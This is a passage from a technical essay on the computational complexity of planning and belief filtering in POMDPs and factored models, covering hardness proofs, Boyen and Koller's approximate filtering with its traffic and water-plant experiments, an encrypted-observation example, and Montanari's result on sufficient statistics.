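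In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) give a construction in which the decision is much harder to compute than the belief. They show that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best achievable reward to within a fixed percentage for every POMDP with no negative rewards only if P = PSPACE. This holds even if the permitted error is 99%.

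Their proof uses a theorem about interactive proofs to convert any problem in PSPACE into a formula game that the best player either almost always wins or almost always loses. The agent plays many rounds. At the start of each round, the process picks a variable and a value for it, both hidden from the agent. The agent then sets some of the formula's variables, and coin flips set the rest. If the hidden variable gets a different value from the one picked, the round ends without reward. Otherwise, the process goes through the formula clause by clause, and the agent has to repeat the values it contains.

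The agent could cheat by giving whatever answer satisfies the current clause. But if it changes its answer for the secret variable, it is removed from the game and earns nothing in later rounds. Any of the n variables might be the secret one, so a cheating agent has at least a 1/n chance of being caught, which limits how much cheating can add to its total reward. For example, with 20 variables, 4,000 rounds and an error probability of 1/1,024 in the underlying formula game, the best total reward is above 3,996 in one case and below 44 in the other, so even a very rough estimate of it would distinguish the two cases.

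The belief is easy to maintain here too. Once the variables have their values, and as long as the round has not ended, the secret pair must be one of the n pairs that match those values, all equally likely.

This proof can be combined with the argument for Corollary 1. Suppose a small, fast controller could always obtain a fixed share of the best possible reward. One could then settle any question in PSPACE by guessing such a controller and estimating its reward from simulated runs, which would again place PSPACE in the second level of the hierarchy. Preparation therefore can't guarantee good performance in every POMDP either, if the controller must be small and fast.

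Lusena and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results, and some conditions make approximate planning easier. For example, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in slightly more than polynomial time if each observation lets the agent guess the state correctly with at least some fixed probability.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that exact planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable, settling a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy exceeds a given level of performance. This is a stronger kind of result than PSPACE-hardness because it does not depend on assumptions about P and holds however much time and memory an algorithm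 has.

Their proof adapts a result about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a string and change state at random after each letter. No algorithm can always determine whether such a machine accepts some string with probability above a given threshold. In the corresponding control problem, the agent chooses the letters and receives no observations. It can easily compute its belief after any given string, but no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough string exists.

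Undecidability matters less in practice when later rewards count for less. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) points out that the exact problem is undecidable for discounted rewards, but the approximate version reduces to a finite number of steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01. An algorithm can ignore those steps and solve the remaining finite problem, although this may take impractically long. Problems without discounting can be harder. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) identifies a special class in which an algorithm can approximate the best probability of ever reaching a goal, but the algorithm takes triply exponential time.

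### Planning for agents without beliefs

If beliefs caused the difficulty, it should disappear for agents without them. A memoryless controller chooses each action using only the latest observation, and a finite-state controller adds a fixed set of memory states. Both are small and quick to run, so any remaining difficulty lies in finding a good one. The table shows the complexity of deciding whether some controller of a given kind reaches a given target.

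| What the controller can use | Horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Finite | PSPACE-complete |
| The time, but no observations | Finite | NP-complete |
| The latest observation | Finite | NP-complete |
| The time, the latest observation and a small memory | Finite | NP-complete |
| Nothing; it repeats one action | Infinite, discounted | Polynomial time |
| Nothing; it draws each action from one fixed distribution | Infinite, discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE, not known to be in NP |

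Restricting the controller reduces the difficulty from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete in several cases. A designer who guesses a good small controller can check its performance quickly. However, the problem becomes easy only when the controller repeats a single action.

Lusena and colleagues sketch the proof for memoryless controllers, which goes back to Michael Littman's 1994 work. The process goes through a formula one literal at a time (a literal is a variable or its negation), and the agent sees only the name of the current variable. If the agent's answer satisfies the literal, the process moves on to the next clause. Otherwise the process moves on to the next literal in the same clause, and the agent loses if none is left. A memoryless agent must give the same answer every time it sees a given variable, so it can win only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. Finding its best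 policy therefore amounts to solving the formula.

An agent with a belief always knows which literal comes next, because the process starts in a known state and nothing in it is random. It gives the answer that satisfies this literal, even if it gave the opposite answer in an earlier clause. It therefore wins every time, including on formulas that no assignment satisfies. Without the belief, this trivial decision becomes an NP-hard search, and the result can be worse.

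Approximation doesn't help the memoryless agent much either. Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy within a fixed percentage of the best one, and none can always find a policy at least as good as the average memoryless policy.

Randomising the actions can improve a memoryless controller, but it doesn't make the best one easy to find. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, study a "blind" controller that draws every action from one fixed distribution. In their proof, each action moves the agent to a chosen point of a network, and the agent is penalised if it chooses its current point or a neighbour of that point. Its best strategy is to choose evenly among the points of the largest set in which no two are neighbours. If that set has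 j points, the agent is penalised on a fraction 1/j of its moves, apart from a constant that reflects its random starting point. Finding the size of that set is a well-known NP-complete problem.

An agent that remembers its last action knows exactly where it is. Each point has only three neighbours, so in any network of this kind with more than four points, the agent can avoid a penalty on every move after its first.

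Giving the controller more memory doesn't remove the difficulty. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013) prove in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether some finite-memory controller can keep the long-run average reward above a given level with probability 1. Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016), in *Open Problem*, list finding a good randomised memoryless policy, even approximately and under mild conditions, as an unsolved problem. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, consider only plans short enough to write down, and find that in factored models even evaluating a given list of actions is about as hard as the counting problems in #P.

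### From hard planning to missing posteriors

These theorems don't support the inference that the difficulty of planning keeps agents from holding posteriors. In the formula game, maintaining the belief takes only 100 bits of memory and a few hundred comparisons per step, while choosing an action may require searching a trillion sequences. An agent that can't do the search therefore gains almost nothing by dropping the belief.

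Planning can also be hard when the agent's belief is a single known state and it has nothing to infer. A chess player sees the whole board and still can't calculate the best move. Lusena and colleagues prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that approximating the best policy in factored models takes more than polynomial time even if the agent always sees the exact state. Kearns, Moore and Russell, with co-authors, describe fully observed factored models whose optimal policies have no compact representation in any standard form.

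A belief can also help an agent that has given up on optimal planning. Lusena and colleagues mention two heuristics for POMDPs that use one: act as if the most probable state were the true one, or choose the action that reveals most about the state. In the formula game, the agent can use a standard trick from algorithm design. For each possible value of the next variable, it calculates what its expected cost would be if coin flips set all the remaining variables:

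estimated cost = (1/m) · Σ 2⁻ᵘ

The sum runs over the clauses that would still be open, and u is the number of variables in the clause without a value yet. The agent then chooses the value with the lower estimate. This takes one pass over the clauses per option, and the agent's expected cost is no higher than if it flipped coins for its own variables too. If every clause contains three different variables, that expected cost is therefore at most 1/8, whether or not the formula is true.

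The rule can still go wrong. Suppose the agent sets x₁, a coin sets x₂, and the agent then sets x₃. The clauses are (x₁ or x₃), (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂). The estimated fraction of unsatisfied clauses is 1/6 if x₁ is true and 1/4 if it is false, so the agent makes x₁ true and leaves 1/6 of the clauses unsatisfied on average. It could have satisfied all three by making x₁ false and then x₃ true. The agent's belief is exact throughout, and the mistake comes from treating x₃ as a coin flip when the agent will control it.

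Hard planning might still affect what an agent remembers, but only indirectly. An agent that can't find the best policy may settle for one that ignores most of the evidence. For instance, it might choose values for all its variables in advance and then only need to count the steps. The marks would be useless to this agent, and if memory were scarce it should delete them, as in Wentworth's argument about regulators. An agent that used the estimated costs would have a reason to keep the marks, although planning is equally hard for both agents. PSPACE-hardness doesn't determine which policy a bounded agent will adopt.

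The belief is easy to compute in the formula game because only m clauses could be the secret one and the agent can list them all. The case for dropping exact posteriors would be stronger in a model with too many possible hidden states to list.

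## Many interacting variables: a belief too large to write down

A factory with 100 machines, each either working or faulty, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰. No agent can go through that many states one at a time, though it could do so with the clauses of the formula game. A modeller can still describe the factory briefly with a factored model, of which the standard kind is a dynamic Bayesian network. Each variable in the network has a small table of its probabilities at the next step, with one row for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. If three machines influence each machine, each table has eight rows, and the whole model takes 800 numbers. Boutilier and colleagues observe that operations researchers often keep the state space small by leaving out features they judge irrelevant, but that a planning program has to work for users who lack that expertise.

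The belief generally has no such short description. McAllester and Singh (2013), in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, point out that an arbitrary belief over n yes-or-no variables takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. If the variables were independent, n numbers would be enough, one probability each. An arbitrary belief about 30 machines takes about a billion numbers, and one about 100 machines takes more than all the computers on Earth could store.

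### How independent variables become correlated

A model with few connections can still lead to a belief with many correlations. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; first presented in 1998) gives an example of a small network whose variables start out independent and have only a few connections between them. By the third time step they are fully correlated, meaning that no variable is independent of another even if one knows the values of the rest. With a sensor attached, this takes only two steps.

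A shared influence can make variables correlated. Suppose a power line feeds two machines and has even odds of being faulty. Each machine fails at the next step with probability 0.9 if the line is faulty and 0.1 if it isn't. The two failures are independent given the line's condition, but an agent that doesn't know the condition has to average over both cases, so its probability that both machines fail is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. Each machine fails half the time overall, so if the failures were independent, that probability would be 0.25. The correlation comes from the line's earlier condition, but the belief covers only the current state, and the line may have changed since.

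A shared observation also creates correlation. Suppose two machines are each faulty with probability 0.1, independently, and an alarm sounds if at least one is faulty. Once it sounds, each machine is faulty with probability 0.526. The probability that both are faulty is only 0.053, whereas it would be 0.277 if the faults were still independent.

Correlations like these spread along every chain of influence. Boyen and Koller conclude that unless a process consists of completely separate parts, the belief about its state becomes fully correlated very early, and then it has no exact factored form.

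The history is much smaller than the belief here. A thousand readings from each of ten yes-or-no sensors take 10,000 bits, and together with the model they determine the belief. The agent rarely needs all 10³⁰ numbers. To decide whether to repair machine 17, it may need only the probability that the machine is faulty. It could therefore store the history and compute individual probabilities as needed, if that computation were feasible.

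### What the hardness theorems prove

The factory model becomes an ordinary Bayesian network when it is laid out over the steps of the log. In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table of probabilities given its "parents", the variables that directly influence it, and no chain of influence returns to its start. Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. A network can set the variables of a logical formula by fair coin flips and then evaluate the formula, so the formula has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when some assignment satisfies it. As Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, it is therefore also NP-hard to estimate the probability within any fixed percentage, because such an estimate would reveal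 whether the true value is zero.

Inference can be hard even when a solution obviously exists. The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) has no negations, so setting every variable to true satisfies it. Finding the probability that it is true under fair coin flips requires counting the satisfying assignments, which are five of the eight possible. Roth (1993) proves in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that this counting is intractable for formulas without negations, even with severe limits on clause length and on how often each variable occurs. For most of the restricted classes he studies, approximating the count is also intractable.

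Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a posterior is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate a conditional probability to within a fixed error below 1/2. Always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so no such algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than one that ignores the evidence. Kwisthout adds that Dagum and Luby's proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that randomised algorithms can't do better either, unless they can solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

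A simple construction shows how one observation can make a probability this hard to estimate. Suppose we set each of a formula's n variables by a coin flip, then flip one more coin, called the switch, and n + 10 spare coins. A light comes on if the switch lands heads and the formula is true, or if the switch lands tails and every spare coin lands heads. If the light is on and no assignment satisfies the formula, the switch must have landed tails, so the probability that it landed heads is 0. If even one assignment satisfies the formula, the first case is at least 1,024 times as likely as the second, so the probability that the switch landed heads is above 0.999. An algorithm that could estimate this probability to within 0.49 would reveal whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

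The difficulty comes from the evidence. Without any observations, an agent can simulate the model 2,000 times, and the fraction of runs in which machine 17 is faulty will be within 0.05 of the true probability at least 95% of the time, however many machines there are. With observations, the agent can discard every simulation that disagrees with them. Kwisthout notes that the amount of computation then depends on how probable the evidence was. When the log is long, almost every simulation disagrees with some reading and is discarded.

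### Models in which exact filtering stays cheap

In linear-Gaussian models, the variables are continuous, and each next value and each sensor reading is a weighted sum of current values plus normally distributed noise. If the starting belief is a normal distribution, every later belief is too. For 100 variables, it takes 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances, which record every correlation exactly. Engineers have updated such beliefs since 1960 with the Kalman filter, which takes roughly n³ multiplications per step for n variables. The belief can lose this compact form when the model departs from these assumptions. Boyen and Koller mention processes that mix continuous and discrete variables, where the belief becomes a mixture of normal distributions and the number of distributions can grow exponentially. If the system switches at random between two modes at each step, there can be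 about a billion of them after 30 steps.

Exact inference is also fast in weakly connected networks. Connection is usually measured by treewidth. To find it, one sorts the variables into overlapping groups and arranges the groups in a tree. Each variable must share a group with all its parents, and the groups containing any given variable must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. The standard algorithm passes tables of probabilities between neighbouring groups. For yes-or-no variables, a group of four needs a table with 16 entries, and a group of 40 needs about a trillion. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag note in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the running time is linear in the size of the network if the treewidth stays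 below a fixed limit.

They also argue that an efficient general algorithm requires low treewidth, but their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson reported in 2026 had been refuted. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha reach a similar conclusion without that hypothesis in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012). Their theorem assumes that polynomial-size advice does not make NP-complete problems easy, and it relies on a hypothesis about graphs that mathematicians have since proved. Under these assumptions, any family of networks with ever higher treewidth has some choice of probabilities that makes inference take more than polynomial time in the treewidth, though inference may still be easy for other choices.

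Low treewidth is of limited help in filtering, because each time step adds another copy of the variables. If 1,000 machines stand in a row and each influences only its neighbours, the graph of their states over three steps is a long, thin strip with low treewidth. Over 1,000 steps, the graph is a square with a treewidth of at least about 1,000.

A third exception concerns approximate inference. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that their hardness result applies to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If no variable's probabilities differ too much between one setting of its parents and another, random sampling gives good estimates in polynomial time. However, Kwisthout notes that the number of observed variables must also be limited, or approximation becomes NP-hard again. Many weak readings of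 the same quantity can together amount to a single, almost certain reading. A filter keeps receiving readings, so their number eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

### Updating and projecting

Boyen and Koller propose to store a simpler belief and accept some error. The designer divides the variables into groups, and the agent stores the belief as a product of one distribution per group, as if the groups were independent. Each time an observation arrives, the agent applies one step of the exact filter to this product, which usually makes the groups correlated. It then computes each group's own distribution and discards the correlations, which gives the closest product to the updated belief, as measured by KL divergence.

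With 100 yes-or-no variables in 20 groups of five, the stored belief takes 620 numbers. The agent can compute each group's updated distribution by running the tree algorithm on a network that covers only two time steps, so it never has to write out the full updated belief. This is fast if that network has low treewidth.

For the two machines on the power line, the projection keeps the correct failure probability of 0.5 for each machine but changes the probability that both fail from 0.41 to 0.25. The KL divergence from the correct belief is 0.22. If the agent then sees that one machine has failed, it should raise the probability for the other to 0.82, but the product leaves it at 0.5. A lost correlation can therefore cause errors about individual machines later, and thousands of projections might together make the belief useless.

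### Why old errors fade

Random change in the world limits this accumulation. Boyen and Koller measure the amount of random change by the mixing rate γ, the smallest overlap between the next-step distributions of any two states:

γ = min over states i and k of Σⱼ min( P(j | i), P(j | k) )

For the alarm machine, the next-step probabilities of the two regimes are 0.8 and 0.2 from one starting regime, and 0.2 and 0.8 from the other, so γ = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Let φ be the true belief and ψ the approximate one, and let φ′ and ψ′ be the same beliefs after the transition. The contraction theorem is

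D(φ′ ‖ ψ′) ≤ (1 − γ) · D(φ ‖ ψ)

where D is the KL divergence. Suppose one observer knows that the machine is in the high-alarm regime, and another gives even odds. The divergence between their beliefs is 0.693. After one transition their forecasts are 0.8 and 0.5, and the divergence is 0.193, well below the guaranteed 0.416.

The proof splits each transition into two stages. One can simulate each step of the alarm machine by tossing a biased coin. With probability 0.4, the new regime is drawn at random, regardless of the old one; otherwise, the regime stays the same. This gives the right probability of staying, 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. A random draw removes the effect of any disagreement about the old regime, so the disagreement persists only in the other 60% of cases. The proof shows that a split of this kind exists for any two beliefs and any transition table.

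Conditioning on an observation does not increase the KL divergence on average, although a particular observation can. If each projection adds an error of at most ε, the expected total is therefore at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε / γ

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.4, the total stays at or below 0.025 however long the process runs. A divergence of 0.025 means that no event's probability is wrong by more than 0.11. With γ = 0.01, the limit is 1, which would allow errors of up to 0.71. The theorem limits only the average error, so the belief may be much worse after an improbable run of observations, though this extra error also fades.

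Strictly, ε is the increase in the divergence from the *true* belief, which the agent doesn't know. Boyen and Koller give a sufficient condition that the agent may be able to check, namely that the projection reduces no state's probability by more than a factor of e^ε.

### Mixing with many variables

The contraction theorem gives an almost useless error limit when applied directly to a large factored model. Boyen and Koller consider N yes-or-no variables that each flip independently with probability δ at every step. Each variable alone has a mixing rate of 2δ, but the rate for the whole process is at most (4δ)^(N/2). With δ = 0.05 and 20 variables, the individual rate is 0.1 and the joint rate is at most about one in ten million. An ε of 0.01 would give an error limit of about 100,000.

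The process itself can make disagreement about the whole pattern fade extremely slowly at first. Suppose all the variables are 0 and the true belief is certain of this, while the approximate belief gives some probability to their all being 1. One step changes a few variables in either case, but getting halfway from one pattern to the other would take about ten simultaneous flips, so the two sets of likely outcomes hardly overlap.

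The problem disappears if the approximate belief treats the variables as independent. Boyen and Koller prove that for separate subprocesses, the contraction is at least as fast as that of the slowest subprocess, even if the variables are highly correlated in the true belief. In the example, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.1 for any number of variables. Discarding correlations adds error at each step, but it also makes old errors fade faster.

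Subprocesses that influence one another have a weaker guarantee. If each depends on at most r subprocesses and influences at most q, counting itself in both cases, and each has a mixing rate of at least γ, the rate for the whole is at least

γ* = (γ / r)^q

With γ = 0.4 and r = q = 2, γ* is 0.04, so the error limit is 25 times ε. If each subprocess influences four others and still depends on two, the limit is 625 times ε. Outgoing influences raise the limit because an error about one variable can persist in every other variable it affects.

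### Traffic and waste water

Boyen and Koller tested the method on two existing networks, BAT for monitoring freeway traffic and WATER for monitoring a water purification plant. They drew observations at random from each model and compared the approximate belief with the exact one at every step. The BAT belief covers ten variables, which form two weakly connected groups of five. An approximate update using these groups took 0.11 seconds on a workstation of the time, compared with 1.72 seconds for exact inference. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the KL divergence averaged 0.0007, peaked at 0.065 and showed no upward trend.

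They also tried two other ways of dividing the BAT variables, one that split the natural groups further and one that ignored the network's structure:

| Groups | Speed-up | Average KL divergence | Guaranteed mixing rate γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5, following the structure | 15 times | 0.0006 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1, splitting those groups | 20 times | 0.015 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 + 3 + 4, ignoring the structure | 20 times | 0.13 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

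Ignoring the structure made the error about 200 times larger for a small gain in speed. The theorem can't explain why the best division did so well, so the evidence for the method on this network comes from the experiment. With γ* = 4 × 10⁻⁸, even an ε of one in a million gives an error limit of 25, tens of thousands of times the measured error.

On WATER, an update took 0.19 seconds with three separate groups of variables, 31 times faster than the 6.02 seconds for exact inference. The divergence averaged 0.006 over 3,000 steps and stayed below 0.06 except for one peak of 0.14. Overlapping groups, which preserve some of the correlations, reduced the average to 0.0015 and the maximum to 0.018, but were only 13 times faster than exact inference. Observations made the error vary more from step to step but usually made it much lower on average.

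Both networks had to be small enough for exact inference so that the method's results could be compared with the exact ones. The savings should be far larger with 100 variables, but the experiments don't show how accurate the method would be at that size.

### Planning with simplified beliefs

McAllester and Singh examine what happens when an agent chooses its actions with such a belief. Their planner, which adapts an algorithm by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, looks ahead through a tree of possible futures. It considers every action at each step, samples some of the observations that might follow, and computes a simplified belief for each branch. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the best possible total is at most 10. Their theorem then limits the expected loss to

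δ + 300 · √(2ε/γ)

where δ is the loss due to sampling and limited look-ahead.

To keep the second term below 1, ε/γ has to be below about 0.0000056. Substituting the average divergence from the traffic experiment, 0.0007, for ε/γ makes the term about 11, which is more than the agent could earn in total. The theorem shows that better beliefs eventually lead to better decisions, but not that a belief as accurate as the one in BAT is good enough to act on.

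A second theorem covers processes that mix slowly or not at all. For these, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to elapsed time, because old errors may never fade. With the same rewards, the limit exceeds the maximum reward after about 820 steps if each simplification introduces a total error of 0.00001 in the probabilities.

Planning remains hard even with simplified beliefs. For two actions and δ = 1, the tree required for the planner's guarantee has more than 10⁸⁵⁰ branches. The simplified beliefs may also remain large. McAllester and Singh warn that treating every variable as independent causes an error that grows with the number of variables, so they assume a fixed number of groups, and the groups must grow with the model. Four groups of 25 yes-or-no variables take about 134 million numbers, which is feasible, but the total still grows exponentially in n. They leave open the problem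 of finding conditions under which planning takes polynomial time.

### An approximate posterior, and where it fails

The large factored model is the first case in which the exact posterior is both too large to store and hard to compute. The hardness theorems rule out any efficient general method for computing even single probabilities from a log. A bounded agent that uses Boyen and Koller's method still has something very like a posterior. It stores probabilities of hidden states, updates them by Bayes' rule, and can use them for many different decisions. Other approximations, such as a belief made of weighted samples, share these features. These methods don't prove that a bounded agent must use probabilities, but they do mean that the size of the exact belief is no reason to expect it to do without them.

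The guarantee requires the hidden state to change at random. Suppose two hidden bits never change (γ = 0) and the agent starts with even odds on each. A sensor reports that the bits are equal. Each bit still has a probability of 0.5 of being 1, so an agent that stores the bits in separate groups discards the whole report when it projects. The sensor then reports that the first bit is 1. The exact belief now assigns probability 1 to both bits being 1, but the agent still gives even odds on the second bit and will do so until it gets new evidence. Putting both bits in one group would fix this, but the agent would lose a report on whether the number of ones among 100 bits is odd or even unless it stored all 100 in the same group.

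Mixing alone isn't enough either. If a process flips all its coins again at each step, then γ = 1 and errors from the past vanish immediately. But if the agent sees whether the light from the earlier construction is on, finding the probability that the switch landed heads is as hard as before, even within a single time step. Boyen and Koller's method also requires each update to take little computation. If the process lacks the structure for that, Dagum and Luby's theorem applies again, and it covers every polynomial-time method, whatever the agent stores.

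Their theorem concerns the worst possible evidence, however, which the agent may never encounter. If many assignments satisfy the formula behind the light, random guesses will soon find one, and the problem is easy. If only a few of the 2ⁿ assignments do, the light almost never comes on, so the agent almost never faces the hard problem. The theorem therefore leaves open whether filtering can be hard on the histories an agent is likely to see.

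## Encrypted observations: a summary that is small but infeasible to compute

Cryptographers design ciphers to resist attack for almost every randomly chosen key and message, because a cipher that protected only a few messages would be useless. This is a much stronger property than worst-case hardness. It means that when an agent's observations are encrypted, filtering is hard on the histories the agent will actually see. Filtering can be hard in this way even if the hidden state has only two possible values and the exact belief fits in one bit.

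### A hidden bit and a late key

In this example, a sender tosses a fair coin to choose a bit, encrypts the bit with a scheme that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982, and sends the encrypted bit (the ciphertext) to the agent. The agent later receives the key and then has to name the bit.

The sender needs a modulus N, the product of two secret primes, and a number x that is not a square modulo either prime. (A number is a square modulo a prime if it leaves the same remainder on division by that prime as some square number.) The agent knows N and x but not the primes. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random number r and computes r² for a 0 or x · r² for a 1. The ciphertext is the remainder when the result is divided by N.

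With N = 77, x = 6 and r = 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 24. The key is 7, a prime factor of N. Square numbers that are not multiples of 7 leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. The ciphertext 4 leaves a remainder of 4, so its bit is 0, and the ciphertext 24 leaves 3, so its bit is 1.

Depending on r, any of fifteen ciphertexts can encrypt 0, and any of fifteen others can encrypt 1. The exact filter makes only one update. If the agent receives 24, the probability of that observation is 0 when the bit is 0 and 1/15 when it is 1, so the posterior moves from even odds to certainty that the bit is 1. There are only two hidden states, so the difficulty is not their number, as it was in the factory model, but evaluating P(o | s), the probability of the observation given the state.

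For N = 77, anyone can do this by listing the possibilities. If N has 2,048 bits, each value of the bit has more than 10⁶¹⁵ possible ciphertexts. The *quadratic residuosity assumption* is that, for large, randomly chosen primes, no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can guess the bit correctly noticeably more often than a coin toss would. An agent with the key can quickly test the ciphertext by raising it to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo the prime p. The result is 1 if and only if the ciphertext is a square. For p = 7, the ciphertext 4 gives 4³ = 64, which is 1 modulo 7. The ciphertext 24 is 3 modulo 7, and 3³ = 27, which is 6 modulo 7. For a 1,024-bit prime, the test takes about a thousand squarings and at most as many other multiplications.

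The ciphertext determines the belief as soon as it arrives, but a bounded agent can feasibly compute that belief only with the key. An ideal Bayesian agent would learn nothing from the key, because N has only one factorisation and the agent already knows it.

### Three agents

An agent with unlimited computation factors N, works out the bit and deletes everything else. It needs one bit of memory and is always right. Wentworth's minimal regulator would do the same, since it merges all observations that lead to the same posterior.

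An agent limited to polynomial time can't find the bit before the key arrives, but it can store the 2,048-bit ciphertext and run the test later. Its answer is always right, so its regret is zero. This is consistent with Nayebi's theorem on merged histories, because the agent never has the same memory state for a 0 as for a 1.

Suppose a third agent has the same time limit and only 20 bits of memory. It can do no better than guess, because anyone who knows N and x can encrypt. A codebreaker could encrypt a hundred million random bits, run the agent's summary rule on each ciphertext, and record which bit occurs more often with each of the million or so memory states. If the agent could use its 20 bits and the key to beat a coin toss, some memory states would occur more often with one bit than with the other, and the codebreaker could find them in the table. The codebreaker could then summarise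 someone else's ciphertext, look up the result and beat a coin toss without the key, which the assumption rules out. The agent is therefore right half the time, and its regret is one half.

The polynomial-time agent can store slightly less than the full ciphertext. Multiplying a ciphertext by a square leaves the hidden bit unchanged, so the agent can try many squares and keep the smallest product. In the small example, 58 is a square modulo 77, and 24 × 58 leaves a remainder of 6, which takes three bits to store where 24 takes five. With a 2,048-bit modulus, trying a million squares saves about 20 bits. There is also a lower limit, because a summary of k bits would allow the table attack with very roughly 2ᵏ encryptions. By the usual estimate, the best published attacks on a 2,048-bit modulus take about 2¹¹² steps, so a working summary much shorter than 100 bits would allow a much faster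 attack than any published. The minimum is somewhere between these limits, far above the single bit that the exact belief requires.

Multiplying ciphertexts also turns the example into a proper filtering problem. Suppose the hidden state starts at 0 and either flips or stays the same at each step, and the agent receives an encrypted 1 for every flip and an encrypted 0 otherwise. The ciphertexts 24 and 54 both stand for 1 (54 comes from r = 3). Their product is 64 modulo 77, and 64 is 1 modulo 7, so the product stands for 0, which is the correct state after two flips. The agent can therefore keep a running product of the ciphertexts, which is always an encryption of the current state.

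After 1,000 steps, the log contains about two million bits, the running product contains 2,048 bits, and the exact belief takes one bit. The agent has compressed its history a thousandfold using one multiplication per step, but it can't read its own belief. This compression depends on products of ciphertexts reproducing the changes in the hidden state. If they couldn't, the agent might have to keep the whole log or use a more elaborate scheme.

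### A summary that is easy to compute and hard to use

For encrypted data, the smallest summary is hard to find but trivial to use. Montanari (2018), in *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics*, proves that the reverse can also happen. A sufficient statistic can be easy to compute from the data yet too hard to use for a task that is easy with the data themselves.

His example is a network of p yes-or-no variables, each with k neighbours. The statistician knows the network and a number β that describes how strongly neighbours tend to differ. Each variable also has an unknown bias θᵢ towards 1. A pattern x has probability

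p(x) = exp(2β · d(x) + Σᵢ θᵢxᵢ) / Z(θ)

where d(x) is the number of neighbouring pairs with different values. Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all 2ᵖ patterns. Physicists call this the antiferromagnetic Ising model. The task is to estimate the biases from many independent samples.

With all the samples, the statistician can easily estimate θᵢ by looking only at those in which every neighbour of variable i is 0. Among these, the ratio of samples with xᵢ = 1 to samples with xᵢ = 0 approaches exp(2βk + θᵢ). Suppose each variable has k = 3 neighbours and β = 0.6. If variable i is 1 in 8,000 such samples and 0 in 2,000, the estimate of θᵢ is log 4 − 3.6, or about −2.2.

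The sufficient statistic is the list of averages, which records how often each variable was 1. For 1,000 variables and a million samples, it reduces a billion bits to about 20,000. It loses no statistically relevant information and can be computed in one pass. But the averages don't record which variables were 1 in the same sample, so the easy method no longer works.

Montanari shows that no other fast method can replace it in general. The argument uses a function of the list of averages that has a single peak, where its value is log Z(0), the logarithm of the sum when all biases are zero. The function's slope at any point is minus the list of biases that would produce those averages. A fast way to compute biases from averages would therefore give the slope everywhere. One could follow the slope up to the peak, then add up the slope along a path to the peak from a corner where the function's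 value is almost known. This would give a good approximation of Z(0) in polynomial time.

Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved in 2012 that approximating Z(0) is intractable for such networks if β is above a threshold, about 0.55 for three neighbours. Their theorem assumes that RP ≠ NP, where RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Montanari calls this assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and almost as widely believed. His result also covers the traditional method of increasing the likelihood step by step, because that method uses the data only through the averages.

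In the textbook argument for sufficient statistics, a statistician who has only the statistic can generate artificial data from it and then apply any method that works on real data. Montanari points out that generating the artificial data may be intractable. Computational sufficiency, as defined in Vu (2018), *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency*, does not remove this difficulty. It requires only that the results of a chosen set of procedures be functions of the summary, and it sets no limit on how much computation those functions take.

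Montanari's theorem concerns the estimation of fixed parameters from independent samples, not the filtering of a changing state, and it is a worst-case result over networks. The parameters can still be estimated without storing all the data. The easy method needs only two counts per variable, so 2,000 counters, or about 40,000 bits, are enough for the 1,000-variable example. The method ignores many samples, which reduces statistical precision somewhat, but its estimates still converge. This useful summary is about twice as large as the sufficient one, so a designer who looked only for the smallest lossless memory would not choose it.

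### Information for an observer with limited time

Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, which counts only the predictors an observer can run, shows how the three agents' memories differ. The table gives its values for an observer limited to polynomial time, next to Shannon's measure.

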